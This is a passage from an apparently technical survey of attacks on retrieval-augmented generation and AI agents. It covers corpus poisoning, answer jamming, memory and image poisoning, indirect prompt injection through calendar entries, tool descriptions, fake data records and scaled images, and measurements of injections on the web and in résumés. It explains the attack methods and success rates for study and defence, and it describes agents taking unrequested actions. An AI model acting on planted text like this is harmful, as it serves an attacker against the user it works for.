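Here D is the original collection, 𝓔 returns the k passages closest to the question, and 𝕀 is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker can't compute this without access to the model, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that each planted text must meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the text must be among the k passages the retriever returns for the question. Under the *generation condition*, the model must give the false answer when the text is its only source. They expected such a text to remain persuasive alongside other passages.

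The conditions for retrieval and generation can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a convincing false report may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, S for retrieval and I for generation.

They wrote I first, using a language model of the attacker's choice to compose about 30 words that implied the false answer, in this case a short news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple for OpenAI. The program then gave the model the question with only this text and checked whether it produced the false answer. If it didn't, the program generated another text. Two or three attempts were usually enough.

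An attacker who doesn't know the retriever uses the question itself as S and puts it in front of I. The question is very similar to itself under any reasonable encoder, and it doesn't contradict the false report. An attacker with the retriever's weights can instead start with the question and use HotFlip to move the whole text's embedding closer to the question's.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The systems retrieved five passages per question. With the copied question, the attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions across three datasets and eight language models. On Natural Questions with Google's PaLM 2, they compared it with texts that meet only one of the conditions or use other methods:

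| Five planted texts per question | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Optimised passages by Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| Text optimised only to force the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false report alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false report | 96% | 97% |

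The first three rows show that meeting only one condition is useless. The false report alone does fairly well because a report about OpenAI's chief executive already resembles a question about that person. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, the report alone succeeded every time. The comparison also distinguishes PoisonedRAG from prompt injection, in which planted text gives the model instructions. PoisonedRAG plants only false statements, which a model can repeat even if it ignores every instruction in a document.

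The program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When people checked the answers on Natural Questions, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. More importantly, the attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved, so in a typical successful attack the model saw five planted texts and no genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

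### Blocked answers and triggers

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. A restaurant owner, for example, might want an assistant to say that it has too little information about complaints. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this *jamming* in *Machine Against the RAG*. Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives users no claim to check against other sources, and they are used to language models refusing.

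The attacker plants one document and doesn't know the retriever or the language model. The document starts with a copy of the question, which put it among the five retrieved passages more than 97% of the time. The remaining 50 tokens have to make the model decline to answer even though the other four passages are genuine. To find these tokens, a program starts with 50 exclamation marks, picks a position at random and tries 32 other tokens there. For each version, it asks the system the question and compares the embedding of the reply with that of a typical refusal. It keeps the version whose reply is closest to the refusal and repeats the process.

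The optimised document jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the dataset, retriever, model and type of refusal. Shafran and colleagues counted only questions that the system had answered before the attack. A plain instruction to refuse did better in some settings, jamming up to 90% of questions, but jammed only 6% in another. It works only if the model follows instructions in retrieved text, whereas the optimised document contains none.

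The search for the optimised attack took 160 rounds on average. At 32 versions per round, that means about 5,000 edits to the planted document, each followed by a question to the system. This would be impractical on a website that re-indexes its pages only once a day. The documents also worked poorly when transferred to another model, jamming at most 19% of questions. Shafran and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls only a small part of what the model reads, while a jailbreaker usually writes most of it.

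They also found that models with higher scores on DecodingTrust, a collection of safety tests, were more vulnerable to jamming. Models earn part of that score by declining unsafe requests, and jamming exploits the same tendency. DecodingTrust's adversarial robustness test uses changes a person is unlikely to notice, such as substituted words, and doesn't measure whether one document can suppress an answer.

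*Phantom* (2024) describes an attack that depends on a trigger. The system retrieves the planted document only when a question contains a particular word, such as a company's name. The document then causes the behaviour the attacker chose, which can be a refusal, a damaging statement about the company or a leak of private information. Shafran and colleagues describe the document as having three parts: one optimised for retrieval when the trigger appears, one optimised to produce the desired output, and one that states that output as an instruction. For some goals, including refusals, the second part is unnecessary. The attacker doesn't need to guess the whole question but does need the weights of both the retriever and the language model. The attack resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker alters the document collection rather than the training data.

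### Typing errors, pictures and captions

All these attacks add new documents, so there is no original to compare them with. An attacker can also make small changes to a document already in the collection. GARAG, a 2024 attack by Cho and others, does this by adding typing errors. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes these errors as low-level perturbations and lists the attack alongside PoisonedRAG. A reader would still take the same facts from the document, so the correct answer is known in advance, as it is for a slightly altered photograph. However, the retriever may no longer return the damaged document, so the attacker has to account for the retriever as well as the model that writes the answer.

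Attackers can also use older text attacks to build planted passages. When Zou and colleagues had access to the retriever, they tried TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, instead of HotFlip. The planted texts read more naturally and succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset, but took longer to compute.

Perturbed images can also be used to attack retrieval systems that store pictures. MM-PoisonRAG, an earlier attack, changes both the picture and its text. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) argue that heavy changes to a picture lower its quality and that forensic software may detect them. Their attack changes only the picture's metadata, such as its caption or tags. This suits a news archive or shop where outsiders can edit descriptions but not photographs.

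The retriever in their model scores a picture and its metadata together:

$$\mathrm{score} = \alpha \, \langle e_q, e_{\mathrm{img}} \rangle + (1 - \alpha) \, \langle e_q, e_{\mathrm{meta}} \rangle$$

The three embeddings belong to the query, the picture and the metadata, and α sets how much the picture counts. If α is 0.5 and the picture's similarity to the query is 0.3, an attacker who rewrites the caption to raise the caption's similarity to the query from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the total from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing the picture.

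A caption that has nothing to do with its picture would look suspicious, so Edemacu and Shokri require its similarity to the picture to stay above a threshold τ. A language model writes many captions that contain the false claim, and the attack discards those with similarity below τ and keeps the one closest to the query. The threshold limits the attacker much as a norm bound does, but a caption can match the picture closely and still give the wrong year or name.

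With one false caption per question, the attack succeeded in up to 91% of cases on MultimodalQA, where the system retrieved a single entry, and up to 66% on WebQA, where it retrieved two. An attack counted as successful whenever the system's answer appeared in the false caption, which could include correct answers that the caption happened to mention. The drop in accuracy, up to about 27% on MultimodalQA, is therefore a useful second measure. Some of the retrievers were weak even before any attack. SigLIP found the right picture for only 15% of MultimodalQA questions, compared with 97% for CLIP.

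### What the attacker must control and know

The most basic assumption is that the attacker can add text to the collection. People can normally do this on review sites, forums and the open web. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. When Zou and colleagues added their own malicious texts to a system with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded for at least 91% of questions, but they inserted the texts directly, so no editor could remove them. A company's internal files are much harder to reach without an insider or a route such as a customer feedback form.

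Attackers also need some idea of what people will ask. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete training set of questions. Their results do carry over to new questions, however. The jamming attack assumes the attacker knows the exact wording, which is realistic if the system fills in a standard questionnaire. PoisonedRAG copies the expected question into its planted text, but it usually works with other wordings too. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web searches. Dense retrievers are designed to match different wordings of the same question, which helps attackers as well as users.

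In many systems, a *reranker* compares the question with each retrieved candidate more carefully and chooses which passages reach the model. This should remove gibberish that scores well only because of a quirk in one encoder. It is less likely to help against PoisonedRAG, whose texts are about the question. The closest test by Zou and colleagues used CRAG, in which a separate model judges the quality of the retrieved passages. Depending on the dataset, the attack with copied questions still succeeded for 74% to 78% of questions, about 17 to 23 percentage points less than without CRAG.

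Genuine passages that contradict the planted ones help more. When the system retrieved 50 passages per question on HotpotQA, five of them planted by the attacker, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. That rate is still high given that nine tenths of the passages were genuine, and the model had to process ten times as much text for every question.

### Filtering, voting and their costs

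A common filter measures *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It works against the word strings by Zhong and colleagues but fails against PoisonedRAG, because a language model wrote the false report and the copied question is ordinary English. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most planted texts also removed many legitimate ones. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, since each planted text was worded differently. *RevPRAG* tries to recognise a poisoned answer from the language model's internal activations, which the operator of a system built on a commercial model usually cannot access.

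Many systems now combine dense retrieval with word matching, which defeats passages that exploit only the embedding. This combination offers little protection against a text that begins with the user's question, because that text also matches the question's words.

Another approach has the model answer the question from each passage separately, then combines the answers, for example by majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages, three honest ones that support the correct answer and two planted ones. A model that reads all five together might follow the planted ones because they are more direct. In a vote, the correct answer wins three to two, however persuasive the planted passages are. As with randomized smoothing, the protection holds against any attack within a set limit, here on the number of planted passages.

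Attackers can easily exceed that limit. In the standard PoisonedRAG test, all five retrieved passages are usually planted, so the false answer would get all five votes. Genuine passages often don't contain the answer. If only one of ten does and the other nine are just on the topic, two planted texts are enough to outvote it. The system also has to run the model once per passage, and it can't answer questions that require combining facts from two passages. Retrieving more passages makes room for more correct votes but requires more model runs.

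Most of these defences have been tested only against fixed attacks. Zou and colleagues, for example, rephrased the questions after writing the planted texts, so the attacker could not prepare for several wordings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, classifies 28.4% of the literature as data poisoning, the largest category, and 14.9% as general defence frameworks. The survey brings together datasets and evaluation standards because researchers had lacked a common basis for comparison. The attacks described here mostly use question-answering datasets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but each team chooses its own number of planted texts, number of retrieved passages and definition of success. It is therefore hard to tell whether an attack with a 97% success rate using five planted texts is stronger than one with a 60%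 rate using a single text.

### Search results that agents read

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. An attacker may know what the user will ask but not which queries the agent will write. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on a simple agent that could search a collection repeatedly before answering. The attack's success rate was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO, well below its rates against the basic system.

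In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with fixed attacks underestimate the danger, because real attackers learn from their failures. They built a test in which attack and defence both change. The attacker keeps a pool of strategies, each describing in ordinary language how to write a misleading document. A language model compares records of successful and failed attempts and writes new strategies, and the program keeps those that work best or cover new types of question. Before each new round, the defending agent receives a description of the previous round's strategies in its instructions.

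The table shows HotpotQA results for one of the two conditions that Wang and colleagues report. The first number is the agent's accuracy, and the number in brackets is the attack success rate. FactSwap and AuthChain are existing attacks that don't evolve.

| Agent's model | No attack | FactSwap | AuthChain | Evolved attack, round 1 | Evolved attack, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 71% (8%) | 49% (47%) | 20% (20%) | 22% (11%) |
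| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 67% (8%) | 37% (55%) | 11% (24%) | 9% (6%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 72% (6%) | 52% (34%) | 45% (8%) | 47% (5%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 85% (4%) | 66% (28%) | 30% (12%) | 79% (3%) |

The evolved attack lowers accuracy more than the fixed ones in almost every case, but AuthChain has a higher success rate against all four models. In the first round of the evolved attack, Qwen3-Max answered 20% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on another 20%. The model got the other 60% wrong in some other way or failed to answer them. Wang and colleagues therefore separately measure *paralysis*, in which conflicting documents leave the agent unable to reach a conclusion. The evolved attack is better at disrupting an agent than at making it repeat a particular lie, so which attack is stronger depends on the attacker's goal.

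The models also differed in how well they recovered. GLM-5.1 rose from 30% accuracy in the first round to 79% in the third, when it had descriptions of earlier strategies, while Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed. Warnings about known tricks may therefore protect only some models. The warnings were unusually complete, since few real defenders get a written account of their attackers' methods.

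The test environment also favored the attacker, because it inserted the forged document into the search results before reranking them, so the document never had to get into a search engine's index. On the open web, an attacker would first have to get the page indexed and ranked for queries that the agent chooses, a problem similar to the one web spammers face.

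## Attacks on agents through what they read, see and remember, 2023–2026

A successful attack on a classifier or a retrieval system produces a wrong label or answer, which someone may still check. An agent calls tools, so an attacker who controls its next step can send a message, buy something or delete a file before anyone has read its output. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 on mock applications with access to email. Over the next three years, researchers attacked agents through web pages, screenshots, stored memories and tool descriptions. Security companies also began to search the open web for such attacks.

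### From a calendar entry to a porch light

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around a language model. A program keeps a text called the *context*, which starts with the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The program adds the user's request and sends the context to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer.

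Suppose someone asks a home assistant what time their dentist appointment is on Thursday. A stranger has sent them an invitation to a street party and written in its description that any AI assistant should switch on the porch light.

| Step | New text in the context | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of a calendar tool and a light tool | Developer |
| 2 | "When is my dentist appointment on Thursday?" | User |
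| 3 | Call to the calendar tool for Thursday's entries | Model |
| 4 | Two entries: dentist at 3 pm, and the street party with its description | Calendar tool, but the stranger wrote the description |
| 5 | Call to the light tool: porch light on | Model |
| 6 | Confirmation that the light is on | Light tool |
| 7 | "Your appointment is at 3 pm." | Model |

The attack succeeds at step 5. The user's question had nothing to do with the light, but the stranger's request was in the same context as the question, and the model acted on it. The final answer is correct, so testers have to examine the tool calls as well as the answer to find the error. The harm depends on which tools the agent has. Without the light tool, the stranger's request could at most have changed the answer.

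### Pop-ups and image patches on the screen

Some agents operate a computer through its screen. Their software takes a screenshot, a model that accepts pictures and text decides what to do, and the software carries out the mouse clicks and keystrokes. Anything on the screen, including advertisements and other people's posts, is therefore an input. In one early attack, researchers added pop-ups to the environments in which they tested such agents. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents interacted with the pop-ups and failed at their original tasks much more often.

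A pop-up is easy to notice if anyone is watching. Aichberger and colleagues wanted an attack that a person at the screen would overlook, so they returned to the norm-bounded perturbation. Their attacker controls one picture on the screen, such as the desktop wallpaper or an image in a social media post, which takes up about a seventh of the screenshot. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

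$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\left(f(p,\, q(s + \delta)),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \delta = 0 \text{ outside the picture}$$

Here s is the screenshot, q is the step that resizes it, p is the text that the model f receives with it, and 𝓛 is the loss for the output y. The output is a complete program of 33 or 52 tokens, rather than a label as in earlier attacks on classifiers, and the agent's software runs it as soon as the model has written it. One program overflows the computer's memory, and the other opens a pornographic website.

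The model has to write the program exactly. If it had a 90% chance of getting each of the 33 tokens right, it would get the whole program right only 3% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues therefore ran projected gradient descent until every token had a probability above 99%, which raises the chance of getting the whole program right to at least 72%.

Gradients could not pass through two parts of the agent, the *parser* and the resizing step. The parser finds the buttons and other elements on the screen, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in text. The researchers ran it once, treated its output as fixed and perturbed only an area without boxes. They replaced the resizing step with a differentiable approximation, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with JPEG compression.

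The tests used open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision models in a simulated Windows environment. A patch optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but it never worked on a different screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised each patch for 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once. The table gives the range of success rates for two programs, each hidden in a wallpaper and in a post. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

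| Test conditions | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screenshots used to make the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests, screenshots and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

The new screenshots had different icons or different neighbouring posts, but the patch was always fully visible and the attacker's post always came first in the feed.

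The attack's main weakness is that it transfers poorly between models. One patch, optimised for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision together, worked on all three at least 92% of the time but failed on a fourth version from the same family. An attacker therefore needs the weights of the model that the victim's agent uses, and the companies behind many commercial agents keep those secret. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This argument holds if the picture reaches all those people, and it is most plausible for agents built on popular open models.

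### Pictures that corrupt an agent's memory

An agent with long-term memory saves parts of its conversations and later retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest to a new request. An attacker who plants an entry can therefore influence much later conversations. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, plants text entries and optimises a short trigger so that requests containing it retrieve those entries. It resembles the Phantom attack on retrieval systems. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) point out that an attacker using AgentPoison must be able to write to the memory directly. A later attack plants false entries just by sending the agent queries.

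Bouzidi and colleagues designed LUCID, an attack meant to corrupt an agent's memory by changing only the pictures that a user shares with the agent. The attacker intercepts these pictures, for example on a compromised image server, but doesn't know the agent's language model, its image encoder or the contents of its memory. For each picture, the attacker chooses a second one that contradicts it. If the user shares a photo of a healthy lunch, the second picture might show a high-calorie meal.

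The attacker then changes the first picture over 1,000 projected gradient steps to bring its embedding close to those of the second picture and its caption. The gradients come from three public versions of CLIP, an encoder that gives similar embeddings to matching pictures and texts. The attack works only if the perturbation transfers to the encoder in the victim's agent. No pixel value may change by more than 16/255, which is twice RobustBench's L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 and four times its limit for ImageNet.

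Bouzidi and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-4o as the language model. In one version of the attack, the altered picture replaced one in an existing conversation, and the text stayed the same. The agent's replies matched the attacker's picture in 61.6% of cases on average. Swapping in the attacker's picture itself gave about 68%, so the perturbation was almost as effective. In the other version, the altered picture arrived with a neutral message on a new topic, and 58.4% of the replies contained the attacker's false claim.

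The 61.6% measures how closely the replies resemble the attacker's picture, but correct answers fell by only about 17%, partly because the text of the conversation often contained the answer. In the second version, the success rate for every memory system is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each system was tested on only 16 questions, too few for firm comparisons between systems.

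In tests with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, blurring the pictures before the agent processed them reduced the second version's average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. Checking the captions with a language model before storing them made no difference, because a false caption sounds as plausible as a true one. But the attacker did not adapt to blurring or compression, so the results probably overstate how well the two methods protect agents.

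### Tool descriptions

A model chooses which tool to call from descriptions that the tools' developers write in ordinary language, so an outsider who supplies one of an agent's tools has text in the context from the start. Suppose an agent has two weather tools, and the developer of one writes in its description that assistants must always use it first. The model may then send that developer every weather question, along with the user's location. A description can also include instructions unrelated to the tool, which can affect the agent even if it never calls that tool.

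Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, mention several earlier attacks on how agents select tools. In some, the attacker has full access to the model, and in at least one the attacker never interacts with it. The threat model for these attacks differs from that of a malicious web page. Choi and colleagues, for example, assume that every tool is trustworthy and that only the data it returns may come from an attacker. Someone who attacks through a tool description must first persuade a user or company to install the tool, which is harder than posting a comment, but the description then stays in the agent's context for every task.

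### False data in place of instructions

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from treating data as instructions. Choi and colleagues get around them with *agent data injection*, an attack that imitates data the agent has reason to trust and contains no instructions. An email tool, for example, may return each message as a record with a sender and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, but the message's writer controls the body. An attacker can write a body that appears to end partway through, followed by a fake second record that names one of the user's colleagues as the sender. The email tool treats all of this as one body, but the model may treat it as two messages and trust the second.

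SQL injection relies on a similar trick, which programmers can also block by *escaping* the data, or marking each quotation mark so that the database doesn't treat it as the end of a field. Escaping is less effective with a language model, which often accepts punctuation that is only roughly right. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 accepted the false data in 41.8% of cases when the quotation marks were escaped, and in 38.8% when the attacker used dollar signs instead. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with escaped quotation marks.

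Choi and colleagues also attacked agents that browse the web. Such an agent's software turns a page into a list of numbered elements, and the model gives the number of the element to click. On a shopping site, the attacker posts a product review with a line that looks like a "Read More" button and has the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model gives that number to open the rest of the text, and the software clicks "Buy Now".

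The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission to click without specifying which button. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because it gives elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. In similar attacks, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a command from a comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies before publishing, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them.

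Researchers ran 108 data injections and 935 existing instruction injections against an agent using GPT-5.2 in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. Without additional defences, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections.

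The difference between 0.2% and 49.1% is partly due to how Choi and colleagues chose the attacks. They took the instruction injections from a public set that model developers could have prepared for, but they had just designed the data injections themselves. The result shows that resistance to known instructions doesn't protect an agent against false data, but it doesn't establish whether the agent would resist new instructions.

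| Additional defence | Success rate of data injections | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks each action against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strict mode, which tracks where data came from and restricts its use | 0% | 36.5% |

Only CaMeL stopped every data injection, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. The random suffixes helped when the attacker had to imitate a particular field, but not when the agent processed a whole list, for example to add up bank transactions. The agent then included the false entry even though it lacked the suffix.

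### What searches of the web have found

All the attacks described so far were researchers' demonstrations. To find out what people have planted on real websites, Google (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for typical injection phrases. Many matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to sort them, and people checked the results.

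Most of the real injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. Google also found a small number that tried to steal data, and some that tried to delete files on a user's computer. It considered these unsophisticated and attributed them mostly to individual website owners who were experimenting or joking. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media and all email.

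*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* does give counts. Its researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Website operators had planted about four fifths of these injections on their own sites. With two further sources, the total came to 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one purpose:

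| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce meaningless text | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Overriding the AI system's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. Few of the injections threaten a person who sends an agent to the page, and few work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, up to 8% of the time. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

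These searches detect only the kinds of injection they were designed to find. The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and found that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task. The list probably explains part of that figure. False data of the kind Choi and colleagues describe wouldn't match such a list.

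The security company Forcepoint published examples of more dangerous injections in the same week as Google's report. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes a hidden comment with step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and a page whose metadata directs AI systems to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Others are hard to take seriously, such as a request for a poem about corn. Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent carrying out an action, but the evidence is only text on web pages. Neither Forcepoint nor Google reports a payment, theft or deletion that an agent carried out.

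Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", but website owners who copy from one another would produce the same pattern. In the larger study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, although many of their authors were only trying to keep AI systems away. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

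### Hidden text in résumés

Hidden text appears to be far more common in job applications, where applicants can benefit from a machine's decision. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their program looked for text that software can extract from a file but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white background. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

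Based on a manual check of a sample, an estimated 86% of the flagged résumés contained such an attempt. Zhang and colleagues call 1% a lower bound because the program may have missed others. They examined 100 résumés that had passed both this program and a second detector and found no missed cases. This is weak evidence that few were missed, since a sample of 100 could easily contain none even if 2% of such résumés had hidden text. The true rate could therefore be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

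More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions. They were mostly lists of skills, invented experience or text copied from job advertisements. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection too, but it is simpler than the attack by Choi and colleagues because the hidden text doesn't pretend to come from a trusted source. It is closer to keyword spam on web pages and predates screening by language models. From late 2019 to 2023, when many employers searched applications for keywords, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in one of the two collections contained such text. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

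Of three general prompt-injection detectors tested on these résumés, two found no more than 7% of the manipulated ones, and the third flagged almost every résumé, including the unmanipulated ones. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text works better because it doesn't depend on the content of the hidden text.

The study doesn't establish whether hidden text got anyone an interview. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions because many systems sort a résumé into fields, such as skills and experience, before scoring it. *ResumeShield* also cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them used it. The advantage disappeared when many did.

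## Attacks that pass through several components, 2019–2026

A photograph, like a résumé with hidden white text, can show a person one thing and a program another. Most image classifiers accept only one size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so a preprocessor resizes each upload first. An attacker can prepare a large picture of a sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf when it shrinks. The classifier then labels it "wolf", which is correct for the picture it received. Testing the classifier alone would reveal no error, and the preprocessor follows its formula exactly. The failure appears only when both process a picture designed for the attack.

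### A picture that changes when it shrinks

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies some of the pixels and discards the rest. Suppose it reduces a row of nine pixels to three by keeping the second, fifth and eighth:

| | Full-size row | After nearest-neighbour scaling | After averaging each group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200 |
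| Altered | 200, **20**, 200, 200, **220**, 200, 200, **20**, 200 | 20, 220, 20 | 140, 207, 140 |

If software shrinks a row of nine pixels to three by keeping every third pixel, an attacker can control the whole output by changing three pixels. In a two-dimensional image shrunk by a factor of three in each dimension, only one pixel in nine affects the output, and the other eight can still show the original image. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the idea for a 4 × 4 image reduced to 2 × 2, where three quarters of the pixels have no effect on the result.

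Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack. For a large source picture S and a small target picture T, they look for the smallest perturbation Δ that solves

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here ε limits how far the shrunken picture may differ from the target, but single pixels in the large picture may change by any amount. In the row above, two pixels change by 180, more than twenty times RobustBench's L∞ limit of 8 for CIFAR-10. Common libraries shrink a picture first horizontally and then vertically, and each step amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix. The attacker can therefore solve the problem one row or column at a time, without gradients from any neural network.

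The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size, but not the classifier. To find the method and size used by four commercial image-recognition services, Xiao and colleagues sent test pictures that each hid four animals. Each animal would appear under only one combination of method and size, so the service's answer revealed which combination it used. Covering 100 sizes, two software libraries and three methods took at most 150 queries.

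They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all 935 as a sheep or goat with the highest confidence. Microsoft's Azure gave more than 60% of them the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. A black-box attack on a classifier usually needs many queries for every picture or a good substitute model, but here the preliminary work was the same for all pictures.

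### Scaling methods that resist the attack

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which scaling methods are vulnerable. If β is the factor by which a picture shrinks in each direction and σ the width in pixels of the area that contributes to each output pixel, the share r of pixels that affect the result is at most

$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

Nearest-neighbour scaling has σ = 1, so shrinking a picture to a fifth of its width and height uses at most 4% of the pixels. Bilinear scaling, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, has σ = 2 in the libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow and uses at most 16%. An attacker can reduce the share further by starting with a larger picture. For every method except nearest-neighbour, Pillow widens the area as β grows, so it uses every pixel.

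In a study with 36 participants, most didn't notice the hidden picture when OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank the image by a factor of more than five. They always noticed it in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block, also gives strong protection. As the last column of the table shows, the attacker has to darken the whole first group to bring its average down to 20. Quiring and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on area scaling, and in every case the network recognised the target picture. But the attacks overwrote so much of the source picture that the target was visible at full size, so they had no advantage over uploading the target picture openly.

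For developers who must keep a vulnerable method, the researchers designed a filter that replaces every pixel the method would use with the median of its neighbours. The filter stopped all existing attacks and restored the original label in at least 99.6% of cases. Their adaptive attack had little success until it could change about 40% of the pixels around each point, but changing even 20% left obvious traces.

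Few defences in this field have survived attacks designed against them. Quiring and colleagues say their defences against image-scaling attacks succeed because scaling, unlike a neural network, is simple enough to analyse completely. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also concludes that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some preprocessing methods on popular machine-learning platforms are vulnerable by default. However, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a more robust classifier would not help, because the attack replaces the picture before the classifier receives it.

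### Hidden text for AI assistants

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used the same attack to hide written instructions, rather than an animal, in large pictures. The user saw an ordinary picture at full size. When the assistant's software shrank it, the text became legible to the language model and worked as an indirect prompt injection. The researchers demonstrated this on several Google products that use the Gemini models, including a command-line tool, where the hidden text made the agent send entries from the user's calendar to an outside address.

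That demonstration also required the tool to be set up to approve its own actions without asking the user. Correcting the scaler, the model or the permission setting alone would have prevented the theft. Trail of Bits recommended showing users the picture as the model receives it, which is the same remedy as comparing a résumé's visible page with its extracted text.

### Ten queries against a fact-checker

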